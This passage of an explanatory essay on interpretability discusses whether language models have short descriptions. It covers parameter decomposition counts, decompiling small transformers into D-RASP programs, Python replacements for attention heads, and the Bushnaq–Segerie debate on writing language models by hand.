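A subcomponent of an attention matrix takes 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers, and a subcomponent of an MLP matrix takes 3,840. The 9,972 live subcomponents take somewhere between 15 million numbers, the total if they were all in attention matrices, and 38 million, the total if they were all in MLP matrices. The 24 matrices themselves contain 28.3 million numbers.

A closer estimate comes from the second layer, which has 386 live subcomponents in its attention matrices and 462 in its MLP matrices. Together, these take 2.4 million numbers. If the other layers had the same mix, the whole list would have 27.8 million numbers, 98% as many as the matrices, so splitting the program into parts with VPD would hardly shorten it.

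The second layer is an exception, because its matrices have 7.1 million numbers, three times as many as its live subcomponents contain. Storing only the live subcomponents would save two thirds of the space. In theory this should work, since training is meant to allow for always removing the dead subcomponents. But the table doesn't include a loss for a fixed list of live subcomponents. Its losses come from using all 38,912 subcomponents or a different selection for each token.

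An exact copy would also need Δ, which can take as many numbers as the original matrices. The live subcomponents and a Δ for everything they leave out would together take about twice as many numbers as the weights alone.

Using only 205 subcomponents per token doesn't make the program smaller either, because the program must also include whatever selects them. Based on its published dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million parameters, 19 times as many as the matrices it helps decompose. It also needs the original model's activations, so the original has to run first. The decomposition therefore doesn't lower the upper bound on the size of an equivalent program. It doesn't establish a lower bound either, because a shorter program could work in a completely different way.

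The parts list is still far more compact than a large dictionary, which can have several times as many numbers as its model. The list stays short because the parts must add up to the weights. For example, three features can share a plane if their arrows point 120 degrees apart. A matrix that passes vectors in this plane on unchanged has four numbers, and two rank-one parts are enough to build it. Three parts, one for each feature, would add up to 1.5 times the matrix. A reader of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* on the forum LessWrong objected that in such cases the method only returns the whole transformation. The objection is fair if the aim is to find one part per concept, but the whole transformation is the right result for measuring size, because the matrix has four numbers however many features pass through it.

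Storing the subcomponents with different precision might reduce the number of bits in the list. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an error in a frequently used subcomponent does more total damage, so its numbers need more digits. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent used 1,000 times as often needs ½ × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 5 more bits per number. An ordinary weight can take part in both common and rare jobs, so it needs enough precision for the common ones. The researchers assume that all subcomponents are equally sensitive to errors. They offer the argument as a theoretical motivation for their penalty on frequent use, not as a way to compress the model, and they chose the form of the penalty largely by trial and error.

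### A hundred million or a billion parts for Kimi K3

Any count of subcomponents for Kimi K3 is guesswork, because it extrapolates from a single model to one with 100,000 times as many parameters in its matrices. Two simple assumptions give counts that differ by a factor of ten. The small model has an average of 416 live subcomponents per matrix, or one for every 2,840 parameters. Kimi K3's experts contain 92 × 896 × 3 = 247,296 matrices, and each of their subcomponents takes 3,584 + 3,072 = 6,656 numbers.

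| Assumption | Subcomponents | Numbers in the list | Size at 16 bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 416 per matrix | 100 million | 0.7 trillion | 1.4 TB |
| One per 2,840 parameters | 1 billion | 6.6 trillion | 13 TB |

We have little reason to trust either assumption. Even within the small model, the number of live subcomponents per layer ranges from 848 to 3,709, although the layers are the same size. The definition of "live" also excludes anything the model needs on fewer than one token in a million. A frontier model probably stores many facts that come up less often than that, and they would all count as dead.

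The method may also undercount parts that are used on most tokens. A reader of the forum post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worried that the most important circuits might be of this kind, while the method looks for parts that are rarely needed. One of the researchers replied that the method can find constantly used parts, such as the pair that attends to recent tokens, but would have trouble separating many such circuits in the same layer.

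Using neurons as the parts gives a count without any training. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, another Goodfire study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. For each input, they removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main role that a short description could capture. Kimi K3 has 92 × 896 × 3,072 ≈ 253 million neurons in the experts that its router chooses from, which is between the two estimates in the table. Splitting the experts into neurons leaves the number of weights unchanged, since each neuron keeps its own.

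The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but the computation required will be a serious obstacle at the frontier. The small model's importance network was trained on 13 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this took about twice as much computation as training the model itself, not counting the adversary.

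### Which description should be short

A dictionary is meant to give a short description of a model's activations, and VPD a short description of the parameters that each prediction needs. Bushnaq and colleagues would prefer a short description of the computation, and they regard the parameters as "merely a proxy measure".

The difference matters wherever parts interact. Suppose three subcomponents contribute 2, 2 and −3 to a neuron that sets negative totals to zero, as in microgpt. One positive contribution alone gives an output of 2. Adding the negative one makes the output 0, and all three together give 1. The effect of each subcomponent therefore depends on the others, and with ten subcomponents there are 1,024 combinations. A computer can work out any of them from a list of the parts, but a person who wants to understand the neuron needs a simpler rule. Preliminary tests suggest that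 the interactions in the small model are simpler than they could be, but the researchers have not yet described them in full.

Even for parameters, there is more than one description to shorten. Related subcomponents in different matrices may belong to one mechanism, so Bushnaq and colleagues also devised a way to merge them into groups. Each time the model uses a group, the description costs

log₂ k + α × (number of subcomponents in the group)

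where k is the number of groups. The first term is the cost of naming the group, and the second stands for the effort of examining its contents. The researchers choose α.

For example, suppose the model uses two subcomponents 1,000 times each, including 500 times together. With k = 10,000, a name takes 13.3 bits, so describing them separately takes 2,000 × (13.3 + α) bits. If they are merged, the model uses the group 1,500 times, which takes 1,500 × (13.3 + 2α) bits. Merging therefore shortens the description if α is below about 6.6. A higher α leads to many small parts and a lower one to fewer large parts, so the number of mechanisms again depends on what the description is for. The researchers rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents made sense on their own.

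No choice of α turns the parts into the shortest program. Song and Ye trained some networks that learned division modulo a prime number, a rule that takes 30 characters of Python. A perfect list of rank-one parts for such a network would still contain thousands of numbers, because it would describe the matrices that store the rule.

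## Small transformers decompiled into short programs

Decompiling a program means turning it back into source code that people can read. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does this for small transformers, which, like microgpt, are networks of attention and MLP blocks. Some of the resulting programs have only three lines, but a single line can contain a large table of numbers.

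### The language D-RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP in 2021 as a small programming language whose operations correspond to the blocks of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr can turn RASP programs into weights, but nobody had a general method for turning weights into programs. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoided the problem by training modified transformers that convert automatically into readable programs. Huang and colleagues created a dialect of RASP called D-RASP to decompile ordinary transformers.

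A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the token at each position and that position's number. It builds everything else with four operations.

| Operation | What it computes | Corresponding part of a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | A score for each pair of positions, using a matrix that compares two variables | Queries and keys |
| `aggregate` | A weighted average of a variable over all positions so far, with weights based on the scores | Averaging of values |
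| `element_wise_op` | Any function of the variables at one position | MLP block |
| `project` | A score for each vocabulary entry, using a matrix | Final matrix |

One of the models finds the most frequent letter in a string. Without its handling of special markers, the extracted program is:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

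The first line has no `select` scores, so all positions get equal weight and `a1` contains each token's share of the input. If the input is "b a b" with a marker at each end, b's share is 2/5 and a's is 1/5. In the second line, `inp==out` stands for a matrix that is zero except on its diagonal, so each letter's score is proportional to its share. Softmax then gives the highest probability to b.

The program for copying a list of distinct numbers uses `select` twice. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just repeated 14. The first `select` picks the position before each token, and `aggregate` copies the token there as a label, so 23 gets the label 14 and 6 gets the label 23. The second `select` picks the position whose label matches the current token, 14, and `aggregate` retrieves 23 from it, which is the next number to output. The program handles the first number and the end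 of the list as special cases. Researchers had already found this mechanism in language models and call it an induction head. Unlike a circuit traced from one template, the program doesn't depend on where in the list a number appears.

### One variable for every path

Decompilation begins with an exact translation into D-RASP. Before each block, a GPT-2-style transformer applies layer normalisation, which includes dividing a vector by its standard deviation. Huang and colleagues prove that such a transformer can be translated exactly if replacing each of these standard deviations with a constant would not change the output.

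The translation keeps a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers, instead of adding every block's result to one vector. It starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. Each head in the first layer can average either one, so four heads add eight variables, for a total of ten. Huang and colleagues also split the MLP into a separate function for each variable, which doubles the total to 20. The heads in the second layer can average any of these 20, and each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten in the same way.

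The number of lines grows even faster, because each head needs a `select` line for every pairing of a query variable with a key variable.

| Layer | Variables before the layer | `select` lines for four heads | Variables after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 20,000 |

Counting all other lines, a one-layer model with four heads translates to 56 lines and a four-layer model to 16,201,616. Huang and colleagues trained models of both sizes to find the most frequent letter. A GPT-2-style model with 93 layers, as many as Kimi K3, would translate to more than 10⁵⁶ lines even with only one head per layer and unsplit MLPs.

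The models contain much less information than these line counts suggest. The four-layer model has only about three million parameters, but its translation has 16 million lines. Every matrix in the translation is a product of the original weight matrices, so a short loop could generate all the lines from the weights.

### Pruning to three lines

Huang and colleagues prune the translation without ever writing it out in full. They remove connections between whole blocks first, then individual paths, and finally pairings of queries and keys. To choose what to remove, they give each connection a gate and train all the gates at once to keep the output close to the original model's with as few connections as possible. Learned constants replace whatever is removed. For the remaining matrices and MLPs, they try patterns from a library, such as "the same token" or "the previous position". The 56-line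 and 16-million-line programs both shrink to equivalent three-line programs.

Huang and colleagues consider a decompilation successful if the program agrees with the original model on at least 90% of inputs. The program agrees on an input only if its most likely token matches the model's at every position of the answer. The three-line programs agree with their models on 99% of inputs or more. The researchers apply the 90% test before they substitute library patterns. The substitution left the average agreement at 95%, but it lowered agreement to 80% and 86% for two of the published programs.

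The test ignores how confident the predictions are. The library's matrices have entries of 10,000 instead of 1, so softmax gives almost all the probability to one token. For "b a b", the scores are 4,000 for b and 2,000 for a, which makes the probability of a about e⁻²⁰⁰⁰. If the original model assigned 0.1% probability to a, the Kullback–Leibler divergence would be 2.9 bits, even though both would choose b. The three lines therefore make the same choices as the model but may not give the same probabilities.

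### Which models can be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained models with one, two or four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a pattern, such as repetitions of "abab". The training inputs had at most 50 tokens, and the test inputs had up to 150. The researchers expected decompilation to work only for models that also handled the longer inputs, because a short RASP program usually works at any length, whereas a collection of memorised shortcuts may not.

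The results mostly agree with this. Decompilation succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where at least one model generalised to longer inputs. It failed on the other three: copying strings with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and parity (checking whether the number of ones is even). It also succeeded on nine of the 14 languages where a model generalised, and failed on the three where none did.

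Huang and colleagues retrained the same designs from different random starting points, training ten models for each of the eight successful tasks. Of these 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled, but the two groups were not identical. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two models could be decompiled although none of the ten generalised. When the task was to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

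Another experiment used six models that were almost perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones. Three of them could be decompiled once the programs no longer had to match the models' errors on long inputs. For the other three, linearising layer normalisation still destroyed nearly all agreement with the original model. A network can therefore perform a simple task almost perfectly on short inputs in a way that this method cannot simplify.

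These failures don't set a lower limit on program size. In the five languages where a model generalised but decompilation failed, a constant could not replace the standard deviations in layer normalisation. But the pattern for one of those languages, `(abab)*`, has only seven characters. Parity takes one short line of Python, but the best parity model was only 63% accurate on the longest inputs, and an exact copy of that model would also have to reproduce its mistakes.

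When decompilation works, different networks often yield the same program. The ten models trained on the most-frequent-letter task had seven different circuits after pruning, but all ten yielded the same program. The program doesn't record which head or layer performs each step, so it omits some of the differences that make circuits hard to compare.

### The tables behind the lines

Library patterns replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. The remaining operations still contain a matrix of numbers or an unnamed function.

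The program for sorting numbers, for example, has five lines, while Python can sort them with the single call `sorted(x)`. The program's first line contains a matrix that compares every number with every other, which takes at least 150 × 150 = 22,500 entries. The highest scores in each row go to numbers slightly above the current one, so the program tends to find the next number in order. The third line is an MLP for which no library function worked, but the researchers inspected sample inputs and worked out that it picks the largest entry in a vector.

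Programs with the same number of lines can differ greatly in size. Two programs from the same training run, both for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, have nine lines each. The program from earlier in training compares tokens one at a time and adds the scores. With 16 possible tokens, a matrix for this needs 16 × 16 = 256 entries. The program from the finished model combines three tokens into one variable with 16³ = 4,096 possible values, then compares two such variables using a matrix with 4,096² = 16.8 million entries. That is about ten times the model's parameter count, though many of the entries may be zero.

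With Kimi K3's vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, a matrix that compares every token with every other would have 25.6 billion entries. At 16 bits each, this one line of the program would take up 51 gigabytes. A transformer stores the same comparison as a product of two thinner matrices. If a head's queries and keys have 128 entries, as in many open models, these matrices contain 41 million numbers in total. The large matrix is easier to read because its rows and columns stand for tokens, but it takes about 600 times as much space. But if the whole matrix follows a rule such as `k==q`, the rule takes only a few characters, whatever the vocabulary size.

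An unexplained line can also compute a very simple rule. One language consists of strings of opening and closing brackets nested at most four deep. The extracted program has four lines, one of which is an MLP that no library function could replace. The model's vectors have 256 entries, so the original MLP has about 524,000 weights, assuming the usual fourfold expansion. Huang and colleagues inferred three comparisons from the MLP's outputs on sample inputs. An opening bracket is allowed if fewer than four brackets are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none is open. The MLP receives each symbol's share of the input rather than its count, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so comparing the other shares with the marker's share gives the counts. A person can write this rule in a few lines, but the automatic method had not found it.

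### Python programs for attention heads

Huang and colleagues did not apply their method to language models. It also requires a model that stores positions in a table, as GPT-2 does, and most current models represent positions differently. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced some of the attention heads in pretrained models with Python programs, using a different approach.

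They ran simple children's stories through four models, including GPT-2, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a Llama model with 3 billion, and recorded which tokens each attention head attended to. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote programs to predict these attention weights from the text alone. The final set of 1,664 programs, one for each head, cost about $150 to write.

Hayes and colleagues score how closely a program matches a head by adding up the smaller of their two attention weights at each position and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. For example, if a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program gives them 1 and 0, the score is 0.8/1.2 = 67%. With each head matched to the best program in the whole set, the average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for another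 head, which suggests that many heads follow similar patterns.

The researchers then replaced the best-matched heads with programs and ran the models. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16%, or about 0.2 bits per token. But some of these heads may have contributed very little to the output. Many of GPT-2's heads attend mainly to the first token of the text, and in TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs.

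The programs also save little space. They replace a head's query and key matrices but leave its other matrices and all the MLP blocks in place. In the smallest GPT-2, a quarter of the heads together have about 3.5 million query and key weights, less than 3% of the model's 124 million parameters. The programs can call spaCy, a language-processing library that typically relies on its own trained models, and those would add to the total size.

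### One algorithm in models of different sizes

Even if a whole language model has no short equivalent, parts of it might, and those parts might stay small as models grow. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. Sun and Toneva applied the test to sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

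They compared models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, with the Pythia models ranging from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each model, they made variants by changing components that earlier studies had found irrelevant to this task, so the variants should still use the same algorithm. They then checked whether similarities between the models' activations could distinguish variants of one model from variants of another. If they can't, the two models probably share an algorithm. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the average was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two.

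So a program for this task may not need to grow with the model. But it covers only one narrow skill, and the earlier studies found that larger models use more components for it even when the algorithm stays the same. Sun and Toneva also note that a complete symbolic algorithm for predicting the next token is hard to write down.

### Whether people could write a language model by hand

Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, because the training data contains so much varied grammar and world knowledge. But they think it plausible that such a model contains readable sub-programs for individual tasks, and cite induction heads as evidence. Replacing only these parts with code would leave the remaining weights in place. If the code replaced only a small share of the weights, the result would be almost as large as the original file.

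Lucius Bushnaq, later the first author of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took a more optimistic view in the 2023 debate *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. He expected researchers to find unknown algorithms for processing language inside these models. He thought someone who understood those algorithms could then write a language model in Python without training a network, and that it would "do a decent job".

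Bushnaq mainly argues that a model that works well on new text must be simpler than its parameter count suggests. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, as many as GPT-3 has parameters, could fit the training text but would fail on anything new, because it would be little more than a lookup table. GPT-3 does well on new text, so he concludes that its algorithm has a much shorter description. He doesn't see stored facts as an obstacle, since one could treat them as a database and study the program that uses it. But he calls it a "leap of faith" to assume that the short description would look like an algorithm someone could run.

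The argument is strongest for networks with more parameters than training examples. Kimi K2 was trained on about 15 tokens per parameter, so an algorithm much simpler than its training data could still have a description as long as its weights. Requential codes are better evidence that such models can be described more briefly, but one for Kimi K3 would still be far too long to write by hand.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had recently published a critique of interpretability research, accepted that a short description might exist but saw no reason to think people could understand it. He pointed to the circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2 for sentences like the one about John and Mary. Their description was already very long, yet it didn't fully account for the model's performance or explain how the model predicts that a name should come next. Segerie also argued that linguists' descriptions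 of language have always been incomplete, and that some skills may have no short description. Strong chess players, for example, memorise how to play many endgames.

He thought it would be easier to write a new program with the help of AI than to reverse-engineer GPT-4. Bushnaq replied that people had long tried and failed to write such programs by hand, and that the coding assistants of 2023 could do little that human programmers couldn't. He expected an AI capable of inventing the missing algorithms to be too intelligent to rely on safely.

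In 2023, Bushnaq could name only one network that he thought researchers had probably reverse-engineered correctly, a transformer for modular addition. Huang and colleagues have since used the D-RASP method to extract programs for 17 tasks, mostly automatically, which gives his position some support. But people already knew how to program all 17, and the library contains patterns that its designers expected to be useful. The method has not yet found an algorithm that was new to its users, and Bushnaq's plan for language requires finding such algorithms.

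One reader of the debate mentioned a conjecture that about 100,000 bytes of code would be enough for an intelligence as general as a person's, if the program also had memory and data from the world. Such a program would still have to learn almost everything, so it would be comparable to the 1,000 lines of *llm.c*, which can train GPT-2, rather than to the trained model.
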